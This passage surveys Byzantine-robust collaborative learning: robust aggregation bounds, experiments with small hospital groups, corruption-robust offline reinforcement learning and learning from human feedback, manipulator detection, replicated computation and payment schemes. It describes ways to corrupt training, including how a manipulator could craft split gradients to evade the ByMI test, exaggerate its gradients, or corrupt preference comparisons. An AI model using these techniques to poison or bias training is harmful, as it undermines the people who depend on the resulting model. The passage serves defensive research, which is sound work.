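Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) used cost functions of this form in *Robust Distributed Learning* to prove how many manipulators any algorithm can withstand when honest participants hold different data.

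### Gradient dissimilarity

Their result requires a measure of how much the honest participants disagree. Earlier theory assumed that the spread of the honest gradients is at most some constant G² for every model. Allouah and colleagues show that this assumption can fail with just two participants and one parameter x. The first has the cost x²/2, with gradient x. The second has data that carry no information about x, so its gradient is always 0. The spread is x²/4, which grows without limit as x moves away from 0.

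They therefore use a condition with two constants, called *(G, B)-gradient dissimilarity*. For every model x, the honest participants must satisfy

average of ‖∇Qᵢ(x) − ∇Q̄(x)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇Q̄(x)‖²

where Qᵢ is participant i's cost and Q̄ is the average honest cost. At the best honest model the average gradient is zero, so G covers the disagreement that remains there. B controls how fast the disagreement can grow as the model moves away. In the example with two participants, the average gradient is x/2 and its square is x²/4, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

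With f manipulators among n participants, an algorithm can guarantee a bounded error on all problems that satisfy this condition only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

Even then, no algorithm can guarantee that the squared length of the average honest gradient at its final model will be below

G²/4 · f/(n − (2 + B²)f)

For one manipulator, the first condition means that n must be greater than 2 + B². The table gives the smallest such n, and the limit from the second formula for a group of ten:

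| B | Fewest participants for one manipulator | Lowest squared gradient that ten participants can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.031 G² |
| 1 | 4 | 0.036 G² |
| 2 | 7 | 0.063 G² |
| 2.5 | 9 | 0.143 G² |
| 3 | 12 | no guarantee |
| 5 | 28 | no guarantee |
| 10 | 103 | no guarantee |

With B = 0, this is the familiar minimum of three participants.

B is directly related to data coverage. Suppose k of the n − 1 honest participants have equally informative data about some direction and the rest have none. When the model is far off in that direction, k of the honest gradients are about the same and the others are zero. Their spread means B² must be at least (n − 1)/k − 1. If only one honest participant covers the direction, B² is at least n − 2, so the condition becomes at best 1/n < 1/n and fails. Adding more hospitals that don't treat the disease doesn't help, because B² rises with n.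 If two honest participants cover the direction, that direction no longer violates the condition. This agrees with the earlier count of three participants per direction, one of whom may be lying.

### What actual rules achieve

Allouah and colleagues also prove that ordinary gradient descent works with any robust aggregation rule whose coefficient κ satisfies κB² < 1. The squared gradient then falls to about κG²/(1 − κB²), though training slows as κB² approaches 1. With the best conceivable coefficient, f/(n − 2f), this level matches the limit for all algorithms.

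Known rules fall short of the best conceivable coefficient. For ten participants and one manipulator, that coefficient is 0.125, which allows any B² below 8. The trimmed mean has a proven coefficient of 0.84, which allows only B² below about 1.2, and Krum's is above 6.5, which allows only B² below about 0.15. A clipping rule in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* comes closer, with a coefficient of 2f/(n − 3f), or 0.29 in this case, so B² can be up to 3.5. These are worst-case guarantees, and a rule may do better on a particular problem.

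An experiment by Allouah and colleagues suggests that the loss of tolerance also occurs in practice. They gave each of ten honest participants images of a single handwritten digit and added between one and nine manipulators who reversed their gradients. They tested four robust rules, each after a step that averages every update with its nearest neighbours. All four failed once manipulators made up more than a quarter of the group, well short of the half that older theory allowed. A single manipulator among eleven participants didn't stop the training, even though only one honest participant held each digit. But reversing a gradient is a crude attack, and no manipulator posed as the only holder of a digit.

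Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) later refined the bound in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* by including the noise from training on random batches. Without momentum, the remaining error is proportional to κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²), where σ² is the variance of that noise. Momentum removes the σ² part, but they prove that the G² part is unavoidable with or without it.

Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, reach a more hopeful result for regression. They calculate the disagreement among honest participants from the data instead of assuming a value for B. The quantity that replaces B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the number of fresh examples each participant uses per round. With enough examples, robust training therefore works whenever fewer than half of the participants manipulate. More data does not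 remove an error proportional to κ times the differences between the honest participants' true models.

This doesn't help the hospital with the rare disease, because Toso and colleagues assume that every honest participant's inputs vary equally in every direction. They note that participants can rescale their data to meet this assumption if they know how the inputs vary and the variation isn't zero in any direction. Each participant's data must therefore already cover every direction. Their result shows that B² can be small when coverage is good and only the sample sizes are limited, which is a different problem from missing data.

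Reweighting can remove another kind of difference, where participants have the same classes in different proportions. They can weight their examples so that everyone trains towards the same mix. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proves that the honest gradients then become identical as the amount of data grows. However, the mix depends on what participants report, and a manipulator can change it most by putting all its weight on the class that honest participants weight least. For example, if nine honest participants weight three classes at 50, 40 and 10 percent, a tenth that puts everything on the third class raises that class's average weight from 10 to 19 percent. Reweighting also can't help a participant that has no examples of a class.

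### Robust rules in groups of four to six hospitals

Most tests of robust rules use dozens of participants of equal size. Malkani, whose study separated missing data from attack damage, asked which rules work at all in real medical groups. The study tested eight rules in 54,214 training runs, with equal weights and with weights proportional to each hospital's data. Every hospital took a turn as the attacker, and so did every pair. The hospitals' shares of the training data were very unequal:

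| Dataset | Members | Largest shares | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4 hospitals | Cleveland 40.9%, Hungary 35.4% | Switzerland 6.2% (30 patients) |
| Breast cancer | 6 regions | Northeast 28.6%, West 18.9% | Canada 4.6% (40 patients) |
| Skin images | 6 centres | Centre 0 53.4%, centre 1 17.0% | Centre 5 1.9% (351 images) |

Simply counting members rules out several methods:

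| Rule | 4 members, 1 attacker | 6 members, 1 attacker | 6 members, 2 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, geometric median, centred clipping | valid | valid | valid |
| Trimmed mean | same as the median | valid | same as the median |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | invalid | valid | invalid |
| Bulyan | invalid | invalid | invalid |

Centred clipping restricts how far each update can pull the result away from a central point. With two attackers among four members, no rule is valid. Some of these limits apply to the original versions of the rules. The newer scoring for Krum, which counts one more neighbour, needs only three participants to handle one attacker.

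The number of members isn't enough to tell whether a weighted rule is safe. Centre 0 has more than half of the skin images, so the weighted median always returned its update. Even when everybody was honest, accuracy on centre 1's own patients was 43.1 percent, compared with 74.3 percent under a weighted average. The five smaller centres would have lost less than one point by leaving the group. The weighted geometric median had the same problem. When centre 0 attacked, overall accuracy under the weighted median fell to about 12 percent, which is close to guessing.

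One member can also end up with most of the data when another leaves. None of the heart hospitals has half the data, but if Cleveland leaves, Hungary has 59.9 percent of what remains. Excluding one suspected hospital can therefore put another in control.

Malkani recommends ignoring weights when choosing which updates or values to keep, then applying the weights to those kept. A trimmed mean built this way lost 3.0 points to centre 0's attack on top of the loss from its missing data, compared with 25.1 for the weighted median. The study assumes that hospitals report their true numbers of patients. If they don't, a hospital could control a weighted median by claiming to have enough patients.

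### Which honest hospital loses influence

With equal weights, most of the rules gave the least influence to the hospital that sent the most unusual updates. In the heart group this was Switzerland, the smallest, which had 49 to 66 percent of an equal share. Among the skin centres it was centre 0, the largest, which the median gave 48 percent of an equal share, while the smallest centre got more than 1.5 times an equal share. A rule that discounts outliers may therefore discount either the hospital with too little data to be reliable or the one with the most data.

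The effect on accuracy varied too. With everyone honest, replacing an equal-weight average with the median raised average accuracy on heart disease from 70.9 to 72.8 percent and accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6 to 69.8 percent. On skin images, the same change lowered accuracy from 49.6 to 44.3 percent, and Krum, which keeps one hospital's update per round, reached only 23.2 percent. Of the precautions, centred clipping lost the least accuracy. It stayed within 0.2 points of the equal-weight average on skin images and breast cancer and scored 2.5 points higher on heart disease.

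The differences between honest hospitals also let a manipulator's values pass as normal. In one attack, the manipulator sent values one standard deviation from the honest average, well within the normal range. The worst-served honest heart hospital lost 9.5 points under the median and almost none under plain averaging. A lone manipulator who stays within the normal range can move an average only a little, but can make the median of a few widely spaced values jump from one to the next.

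In the study's leave-one-out runs, missing data explained most of the loss when the largest heart or skin hospital attacked an equal-weight robust rule. The split was different among the breast cancer regions, none of which has a third of the data. The measure there is the percentage of patient pairs that the model ranks in the right order of survival. When Northeast attacked under plain averaging, its missing data lowered this percentage by 3.8 points and the attack lowered it by another 18.8. Under the median, the two losses were 4.4 and 3.6 points.

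Separating the two losses needs some care because one common attack builds its false update from the average of all honest updates, which in these runs included the attacker's own. The attack therefore gave the group back some of the data that was supposed to be missing. This could make it look up to 24.9 points less harmful, so Malkani left it out of the comparison. The breast cancer figures are noisy because the test data include only 32 deaths. All the models were linear or used a linear final layer on fixed image features.

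### Coverage in offline reinforcement learning

Researchers have worked out especially precise coverage conditions for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions that bring high rewards. In the offline version, the program can't try actions itself and must learn from a fixed set of records, such as past treatment decisions and their results. Each record contains a situation, the action taken, the reward and the situation that followed.

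*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who can rewrite a fraction ε of the records. It describes each pair of situation and action by a vector φ of d features, with length at most 1, and assumes that rewards and transitions depend linearly on φ. The records have coverage ξ if the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ is at least ξ. This eigenvalue is the average squared component of φ in the direction that the records cover least.

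With enough data, a robust algorithm finds a policy whose total reward is below the best possible by at most a constant times

(σ + H)H² · ε/ξ

where H is the number of steps and σ is the noise in the rewards. More data don't reduce this part of the error. The guarantee is only useful if ε is no larger than ξ. Otherwise the attacker can corrupt all the data along the least covered direction and make the estimated reward there anything it likes, even if the algorithm uses a robust average.

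Thin coverage helps the attacker. Suppose the records cover 20 combinations of situation and action, and the attacker can rewrite 1 percent of them. The rarest combination has at most 5 percent of the records, so the attacker can rewrite at least a fifth of those. If rewards are 0 or 1, this can raise the combination's average reward by 0.2. An action that is really 0.1 worse than another then looks 0.1 better, and the program can't distinguish this from a real advantage.

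These conditions protect against an attacker that can change any records it chooses, including those of the only honest hospital with data on a disease. They may be stricter than collaborative learning needs, because a manipulating participant can change only its own records. Since φ has length at most 1, ξ can't exceed 1/d. A participant with a tenth of the records has ε = 0.1, so the guarantee would allow at most ten features.

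Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, make use of this. The server knows which participant each batch of records came from. For every situation and action, it estimates the value in four steps:

1. It looks up how many relevant records each participant has. With one possible manipulator, it treats the two largest batches as if they were only as large as the third largest.
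2. It computes a confidence interval from each participant's average.
3. It finds the largest set of participants whose intervals all overlap.
4. It averages their values, weighted by the reduced batch sizes.

The method doesn't need every participant to cover everything, but at least three must have relevant records, or 2f + 1 if there may be f manipulators. Its error, unlike that of Zhang and colleagues' method, disappears as the honest participants collect more data on what they cover.

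The server wastes the extra records in the largest batches. If three participants have 1,000, 800 and 50 records, it uses the first two batches as if they had 50 each. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can get a very small error from large batches alone. If the two large batches conflict, the server has to use the third to choose between them, and that batch's 50 records limit how precisely it can choose.

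They measure coverage with three numbers, each relative to a policy that the program should be able to match:

- The first is how often, over a full run, the policy reaches a situation and action on which fewer than three honest participants have data. It counts only honest ones because the manipulator could stay silent.
- The second compares how often the policy visits each covered situation with how often the honest records do.
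- The third measures how unevenly the honest records are divided. It is 1 if everyone has the same number. If one of m participants has Lm records and the others have one each, it is about L + 1.

The last two affect only how much data the program needs. The first adds at most 2H times its value to the error, and collecting more data from the same participants' usual cases can't remove that error. For example, if a policy runs for ten steps and has a 2 percent chance of reaching such a situation, this part of the bound is 0.4, out of a possible total reward of 10.

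When fewer than three participants have data on an action, the algorithm gives it the lowest possible value, so the policy avoids it if anything better is available. This is another way to deal with the hospital that treats a rare disease. The server doesn't flag the hospital as dishonest, and a manipulator can't promote a treatment by inventing records for it. But if the treatment works and no other hospital has tried it, the policy won't recommend it.

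### Learning from human preferences

Developers fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two sequences of actions and say which they prefer. The records contain these preferences but no rewards, so the program infers the rewards. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the coverage conditions to this case, with several agents that each have their own preferences.

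The data still need to cover the situations and actions themselves, so that the program can learn what follows each action. They also need to cover the differences between the two sequences in each pair. If both sequences always include the same treatment, the program can't learn from people's choices what they think of it, however often it occurs.

If the data cover every direction in both ways, the error from corrupting a fraction ε of the comparisons is nearly proportional to ε. A weaker condition requires the data to cover only an equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy, and the policies that result when a single agent departs from it. The error bound is then proportional to √ε. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern for a single agent, with a bound of order ε^(1/4)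 under one of its weaker conditions. Ignoring other factors, corrupting 1 percent of the comparisons gives error terms of 0.01 with full coverage, 0.1 for the square root and 0.32 for the fourth root. Both papers let the attacker choose which comparisons to corrupt, so neither uses the protection that comes from knowing which participant sent each comparison.

### False accusations

A server that tries to exclude a manipulator also has to consider how often it will accuse an honest participant. Suppose it tests ten hospitals, one of which is manipulating, and each honest hospital has a 5 percent chance of failing by bad luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of the nine honest hospitals fails is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 percent. If the server repeats the tests every round, it will almost certainly accuse an honest hospital eventually.

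Qian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ByMI*, designed a test that controls the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of honest participants among those it accuses. It works like this:

1. Each participant splits its data at random into two halves and sends the average gradient for each half.
2. The server computes a robust average ĝ of the gradients from the first halves.
3. It subtracts ĝ from both of a participant's gradients and multiplies the two differences together. With many parameters, this is an inner product, usually after scaling. The result is the participant's score W.
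4. It picks the smallest threshold ℓ for which (1 + the number of scores at or below −ℓ) divided by (the number of scores at or above ℓ) is at most the target rate, and accuses everyone with a score of at least ℓ.

An honest participant's two halves differ from the average only by chance, so its score is about equally likely to be positive or negative. If ĝ is 1 and the halves give 0.9 and 1.2, the score is −0.1 × 0.2 = −0.02. A deviating participant's halves both differ from the average in the same direction. If they give 3.1 and 2.9, the score is 2.1 × 1.9, or about 4. The server can therefore use the number of large negative scores to estimate roughly how many honest participants have large positive scores by chance, without knowing how the gradients are distributed.

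Qian and colleagues tested this with 149 participants on MNIST and 124 on CIFAR-10, each with 400 images. A tenth of them deviated, and the target rate was 10 percent. The table compares the method with Krum's distance scores and with a standard outlier test based on p-values. The first figure is the percentage of accused participants who were honest, and the second is the percentage of deviating participants the method found:

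| Data and deviation | ByMI | Krum scores | Outlier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, altered inputs | 6.8 / 98.1 | 27.1 / 93.8 | 88.3 / 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10, altered inputs | 5.5 / 81.7 | 52.5 / 59.4 | 54.1 / 84.6 |
| MNIST, reversed gradients | 6.3 / 99.6 | 75.2 / 31.9 | 89.2 / 96.2 |
| CIFAR-10, reversed gradients | 5.4 / 100.0 | 78.9 / 26.4 | 79.6 / 7.6 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Krum, which had to accuse 1.2 times the true number of deviating participants. Even with a perfect ranking, about 17 percent of its accusations would have been false. Still, Krum's actual false accusation rates were much higher, and ByMI stayed below its target rate in all four cases.

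The guarantee assumes that all honest participants draw their data from the same distribution and that the server's machine is honest. If a hospital has unusual patients, both halves of its data differ from the average in the same direction, as a manipulator's do. The method will probably flag the hospital, and Qian and colleagues wouldn't count this as a mistake, because they define any participant with a different distribution as deviating. The false discovery rate therefore counts flags on honest participants who look unusual by chance, but not on those whose data really are unusual.

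The method also can't identify a lone manipulator. The top of the fraction in step 4 is never below 1, so with a target of 10 percent the server must accuse either at least ten participants or none. In a group of six hospitals, it will never accuse anyone. To accuse only one participant, the server would need a target of 100 percent, which provides no protection.

A manipulator that knows the test can evade it even in a large group, because it computes both halves itself. Suppose it sends two gradients that differ from the average by (3, 4) and (3, −4). Without scaling, its score is 9 − 16 = −7, which looks like chance, yet the average of the two is off by 3 in the first parameter. Qian and colleagues mainly consider participants with contaminated data and leave more aggressive behaviour to future work.

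## Giving the same data to several participants

A server that owns the training data can give the same examples to several participants and compare their results, rather than relying on chance overlap in the participants' data. A company that trains a model on rented machines can do this, for example. Gauntlet's validator also assigned data to its peers, but it did so to catch copying, not to have work repeated.

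If the computation is exactly reproducible, honest participants who start from the same model and the same examples get identical gradients, so a manipulator can't pass off a false gradient as normal variation. As with the thermometers, two copies are enough to reveal a false result and three are enough to correct it, but now the server decides how many participants compute each gradient.

### Three copies and a vote

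Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *DRACO*, built a training system that gives the same data to several participants. Suppose six participants train a model with one parameter on six blocks of data, and the gradients for the blocks are 2, −1, 3, 1, 0 and 4, which add up to 9. Participants 1, 2 and 3 each compute the first three gradients and send their sum, 4. Participants 4, 5 and 6 do the same for the other three blocks and send 5. If participant 2 sends 40 instead, the server receives 4, 40 and 4 from the first group. It takes the majority value, 4, adds the second group's 5 and gets exactly 9.

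Each participant computes three gradients instead of the one it would compute without copies, which raises the total from six to 18. It still sends only one vector, because it adds up its gradients first.

The trained model is identical to one trained without a manipulator, so any proof that ordinary training converges still applies. Robust aggregation rules can't guarantee an identical model, because they leave an error when honest updates differ.

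DRACO needs 2f + 1 copies of each gradient to withstand f manipulators. Chen and colleagues prove that no scheme of this kind can recover the exact sum with fewer. For example, with two copies and one manipulator, the server can't tell which of two conflicting reports is false.

Groups of three only work if the number of participants is a multiple of three, but DRACO's other method doesn't have this restriction. Suppose four participants share four blocks with gradients 1, 2, 3 and 4, and participant j computes every gradient except number j. Participant j then sends a weighted sum in which gradient i has weight 1 − j/i, which is zero for the gradient it skipped. The four messages are 6, 2, −2 and −6. Plotted against j, they form a straight line that reaches 10, the sum of all the gradients, at j = 0. If participant 3 sends 8 instead of −2, the other three points are still on a line, and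 no other three are. The server can therefore identify participant 3 and still recover the correct sum. DRACO uses complex numbers as weights and a Fourier method to find false messages quickly, but the principle is the same.

Chen and colleagues measured the cost with 45 participants, five of whom sent false vectors in each round, which calls for 11 copies. The table gives average seconds per round for ResNet-152, a large image network:

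| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and decoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| DRACO, groups with a vote | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68.2 |
| DRACO, weighted sums | 23.1 | 39.4 | 12.6 | 75.0 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 253.8 |

The participants did about 13 times as much computing, but a round took only a little over twice as long because communication was so slow. On faster connections, the extra computing would matter more. DRACO's lead over the geometric median comes almost entirely from the 212 seconds the server spent computing the median, so a faster median algorithm would shrink that lead. But the median also never reached 90 percent accuracy on a smaller image network with reversed gradients, while DRACO did.

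### Two copies and a search

A server that can compute a few gradients itself needs fewer copies of the data. Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations*, showed that two copies and one gradient recomputed by the server are enough to protect against one manipulator.

Suppose A and B both compute the same eight gradients, which are 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6. A reports the correct sum, 31. B pretends that the sixth gradient is 19 and reports 41. The server then narrows down the disagreement:

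1. It asks for the sum of the first four gradients. Both answer 9, so they must disagree about the last four.
2. It asks for the sum of the fifth and sixth. A answers 14 and B answers 24.
3. It asks for the fifth. Both answer 5, so they must disagree about the sixth.
4. It computes the sixth gradient itself, gets 9, and knows that B lied. It uses A's sum.

B can't avoid detection by changing its answers partway through. At every step, the two participants disagree about a sum, and the two halves each one reports must add up to its own version of that sum, so they must also disagree about at least one half.

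The search needs very little communication. Gradients are long vectors, but the server can run the search on a single parameter where the two sums differ. At each step, one participant sends a 16-bit number and the other sends one bit to say whether it agrees. With 10,000 gradients, the whole search takes 14 steps and 238 bits from the participants. A single gradient for a model with a million parameters takes 16 million bits.

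With more manipulators, the server can assign more copies of each gradient so that it has to recompute fewer gradients itself. If there are f manipulators and it assigns f + u copies, it has to recompute at most f/u gradients per round, rounded down. For ten manipulators, that is at most ten gradients with 11 copies, five with 12, two with 15, and none with 21. At least u of the participants with a given block are honest, so the server can reject any answer that fewer than u of them support. Each recomputed gradient then exposes at least u manipulators. Hofmeister and colleagues prove that this trade-off is the best possible when the participants work in groups with identical data.

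The search also works when no two participants have the same set of blocks. Suppose three participants share three blocks and each computes two of them, using weights like those above. Their three messages should lie on a straight line. If they don't, at least one participant is lying, but any two of the three could be honest. In *Interactive Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding for General Data Assignments*, Jain, Maßny and colleagues (2024) have the server request the same messages with only some of the gradients included and check whether they are still consistent. The server keeps halving the inconsistent set until one gradient is left, then recomputes that gradient. For one manipulator, this again needs two copies of each gradient and one recomputed gradient.

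Overlapping assignments can reduce the server's work. *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* (Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran, 2025) considers a server that needs every result separately, not just the sum. With ten manipulators, 11 copies of each task and as many tasks as participants, the server recomputes at most six results under the paper's method, compared with ten when groups of participants receive identical tasks. Overlap doesn't reduce the work when there is only one manipulator, because one recomputation is already the minimum with two copies of each task.

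### Fewer copies without exact recovery

A more recent method, from *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (Li, Allouah and colleagues, 2026), gives up exact recovery and gives every participant the whole dataset. In each round, each participant computes the gradients for a few randomly assigned blocks and sends their average, and the server combines the averages with a robust aggregation rule. The copies don't need to match, as they are meant to make honest updates more alike, which leaves a manipulator less room to distort the result.

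If the data is split into ten blocks and each participant gets three, the expected squared distance between an honest update and the true average is about 26 percent of its value with one block each. If each participant gets all ten, the distance is zero. A server can therefore choose how much extra computing to use, and even two blocks per participant help, whereas DRACO gives no guarantee with fewer than three copies.

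### Refereed training

In all these methods, a server coordinates every round. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar search to a complete training run. A client gives the same job to two or more trainers, who must each do all of it. If their final models differ, a referee with little computing power, who can be the client, settles the dispute.

The trainers save copies of the model during training and send the referee a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the model changes. The referee finds the first hash that differs. The trainers then rerun the stretch of training leading up to that copy, saving copies more often, and the process repeats until the referee finds the first training step on which they disagree. The referee then compares hashes for the individual operations within that step, such as matrix multiplications, and recomputes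 the first one that differs, unless comparing the hashes of its inputs has already resolved the dispute. With 20 saved copies at each level, the trainers repeat less than 6 percent of the training.

If at least one trainer is honest, the referee accepts the right model. If all of them are dishonest and their results differ, the referee proves all but one wrong and accepts the remaining trainer's false model. If they collude and send the same false model, the referee has no dispute to settle. Arun and colleagues therefore want trainers who are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, which could happen if they rent from the same data centre.

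Cryptographic proofs don't require a second trainer, but they take at least 10,000 times as much computing as the training itself. Arun and colleagues cite about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 125 million parameters.

### When honest machines disagree

Votes and hashes require honest results to match exactly, and on real hardware they often don't. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Different graphics processors split long sums differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even one device can give different results if it schedules the same work differently.

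Arun and colleagues deal with this by forcing every machine to add numbers in the same order. Training a language model with a billion parameters this way took 67 percent longer on an Nvidia A100 processor and 374 percent longer on the older T4. Their software works only when each trainer uses a single processor, which rules out the largest models.

The alternative is to tolerate small differences. In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a committee checks a hired trainer's work. The trainer first publishes hashes of its saved models, so that it can't change them later. The committee then picks random stretches of the training, repeats them from the saved models and compares gradients. It accepts differences up to three times those measured in honest runs on various processors. This added 14.3 percent to the computation. In tests, it detected every attack that exceeded the limit. Another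 attack was designed to stay within the limit, but it failed to change the model's behaviour as intended.

Random checks can miss a single act of sabotage. If the committee checks 10 of 100 stretches, it has a 67 percent chance of catching a trainer who cheated in 10 of them, but only a 10 percent chance if the trainer cheated in one. Su and colleagues therefore also require a deposit, which a trainer loses after failing a check.

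Stretches of honest training also failed the check, usually less than 0.5 percent of the time, but 1.1 percent of the time when the limit came from training on a different dataset. At the 1.1 percent rate, a committee that checked 100 stretches would reject an honest trainer about two times in three, because one failed stretch is enough for rejection.

### Who needs the data, and who has to be honest

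| Method, for one manipulator where it applies | Who needs the training data | Who has to be honest |
|---|---|---|
| DRACO | three participants for each block | the server and two of the three |
| Two copies and a search | two participants for each block, and the server | the server and one of the two |
| Verde | all trainers and the referee | the referee and at least one trainer |
| OVIG | the trainer and the committee | most of the committee, and whoever measures the tolerance |

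In every row, somebody other than the participant gets its data. This is acceptable for public text or a company's own dataset, but it defeats the purpose of federated learning.

Special hardware might make it possible to check the work where the data are. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor meant to resist tampering even by the machine's owner. The environment recomputes gradients for a small, secret selection of training steps and stops the training if they differ too much from the main processor's results. *Training Witnesses* (2026) instead runs a second program alongside the trainer to produce a proof that outsiders can check without much computation and that reveals little about the data. Its guarantee doesn't rely on the trainer being honest, but it does rely on some lightweight hashing steps being correct.

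### Outside auditors

*FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes outsourced auditing, which lets participants keep their data. The auditor, an outside organisation with its own reference data, scores updates without repeating any participant's work. It does this much as FLTrust does, by comparing each update's direction with that of an update it computes itself. It looks only at the 30 percent of parameters in each update that are largest or most unusual. The server then weights the updates by their scores.

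In a test on CIFAR-10 with 100 devices, half of which sent random noise, accuracy was 73.6 percent, compared with 49.9 percent for FLTrust. When the devices had very different data, accuracy was 63.0 percent, compared with 34.4 percent for FLTrust. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this lead comes from a change to how honest devices train, so it doesn't measure the value of the audit alone.

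Outsourcing the audit means that the auditor, rather than the server, needs reference data. Zhang and colleagues assume that this data comes from the same distribution as the devices' data, and that both the server and the auditor are honest. The auditor also receives every device's update, which can reveal private information. When the data differed greatly, the audit removed some honest devices whose updates were unusual.

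### Correct work on bad data

Repeating a computation can show that a participant did the work correctly, but not that its data were good. Chen and colleagues count a participant as adversarial only if it doesn't return the right gradient for the examples it received. If a block contains mislabelled images, all three participants return the same harmful gradient and the vote is unanimous. Similarly, a hospital that invents patient records and trains on them faithfully would pass every recomputation check, including one by trusted hardware.

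Such checks would still prevent a manipulator from freely choosing its update, which is its strongest means of attack. The sandal attack of 2018 depended on that choice, and mislabelled data alone had no effect. A participant that has to compute its update honestly can manipulate only through its data. This makes the attack much weaker if other participants have data on the same thing, but not if nobody else does.

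## Payments that make deviation unprofitable

A self-interested participant wants the shared model to fit its own data better than everyone else's. It also cares about money, so the server can charge it for the harm its influence does to the others, without having to prove that it lied.

Suppose three hospitals train a model with one parameter, x. Each hospital's loss is the squared distance between x and its own best value, and the best values are 0, 0 and 3. The best shared model is the average, x = 1. The third hospital's loss there is (1 − 3)² = 4, so it would like to pull x closer to 3.

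### The gain from exaggerating

The third hospital can do this by multiplying every gradient it sends by some factor γ above 1. Zhang, Wei and Berry (2021), in *Faithful Edge Federated Learning*, show that if everyone else is honest, training then minimises

Σ pⱼFⱼ(w) + γpₖFₖ(w)

where k is the exaggerating participant, the sum runs over the others, Fⱼ is participant j's loss and pⱼ is its weight. As γ grows, the result approaches the model that participant k would get by training alone. In the example, γ = 4 moves the model from 1 to 2. The third hospital's cost falls from 4 to 1, and the other two hospitals' combined cost rises from 2 to 8.

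Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, calculate how much one participant gains by manipulating its gradients when N participants estimate an average from noisy data. If the participant multiplies its gradients by *a*, then after long training the distance between the model and that participant's own best value is N/(*a* + N − 1) of what it would be without the manipulation. In a group of ten, a factor of 11 halves that distance.

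However, a participant that exaggerates benefits less from the others' examples. Zhang and colleagues simulated two participants with 50 and 400 examples. When their labels differed by only 0.1 on average, the smaller participant did best with a factor slightly above 1. When the labels differed by 2, it did best with an infinitely large factor, effectively ignoring the other participant's data. Participants with unusual data therefore have the strongest incentive to exaggerate, and they are also the hardest to check.

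### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment

Economists have a standard remedy, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment. Each participant pays for the extra cost that its presence causes the others:

payment = (the others' cost at the chosen model) − (the others' lowest possible cost without the participant)

Without the third hospital, the model would be 0, which suits the other two perfectly. The table shows what happens when it joins and reports different best values:

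| Report | Model | Third hospital's own cost | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't join | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 (honest) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

By reporting 9, the hospital gets exactly the model it wants, but its total is three times as high as with an honest report.

Under this rule, reporting honestly is always best for a participant, whatever the others report. The second part of the payment doesn't depend on the participant's own report, so the participant can only lower its total by lowering the sum of its own true cost and the others' reported costs. If it reports honestly, the server chooses the model that minimises this sum. In the example, the sum is (x − 3)² + 2x², which is lowest at x = 1.

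The second part of the payment is a leave-one-out calculation like those used for detection, with an extra training run for each participant, but here it sets a price. Zhang and colleagues shorten these runs by starting each one from the finished model, which is already close to the answer in a large group. During the run without participant k, the others send gradients, and the server uses these to track how much their costs fall. Nobody has to disclose a complete cost function. (The published formula has a sign error that would make every payment negative.)

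Their guarantees are approximate and assume a strongly convex loss, so they don't cover neural networks. They also assume a trusted server.

The promise that nobody loses by joining also depends on how well a participant could do alone. The third hospital's total of 6 is better than the 9 it would have with the others' model. But if its own data are good enough, it can train alone, get a model of 3 and pay nothing. So a payment that gives the hospital a reason to be honest within the group may not give it a reason to stay.

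VCG payments usually don't add up to zero. Here the third hospital pays 2 and the other two pay 0.5 each, so the server collects 3. If the server returned a third of this to each hospital, honesty would no longer be best. The third hospital's total loss, after the refund, would be 5 with an honest report but only 4.5 if it reported 4.5, because exaggerating also raises what the others pay and therefore its own refund. Somebody outside the group has to keep the surplus, or the server needs a different rule.

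### What the price leaves out

The payment includes only harm that can be measured on the others' data. Suppose the model has a second parameter for a rare disease that only the third hospital treats. The others' costs don't depend on this parameter, so the third hospital can set it to any value without paying more.

This is harmless if the hospital is merely self-interested, because it will use the model on its own patients and so wants the right value. Nobody needs to check its update, which is an advantage over robust aggregation, where an honest update may be discarded as an outlier. But a saboteur can also set the parameter without paying. If another hospital admits its first patient with the disease next year, a wrong value will hurt that hospital, even though its past data gave the server no reason to charge the saboteur.

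### Lying to raise someone else's payment

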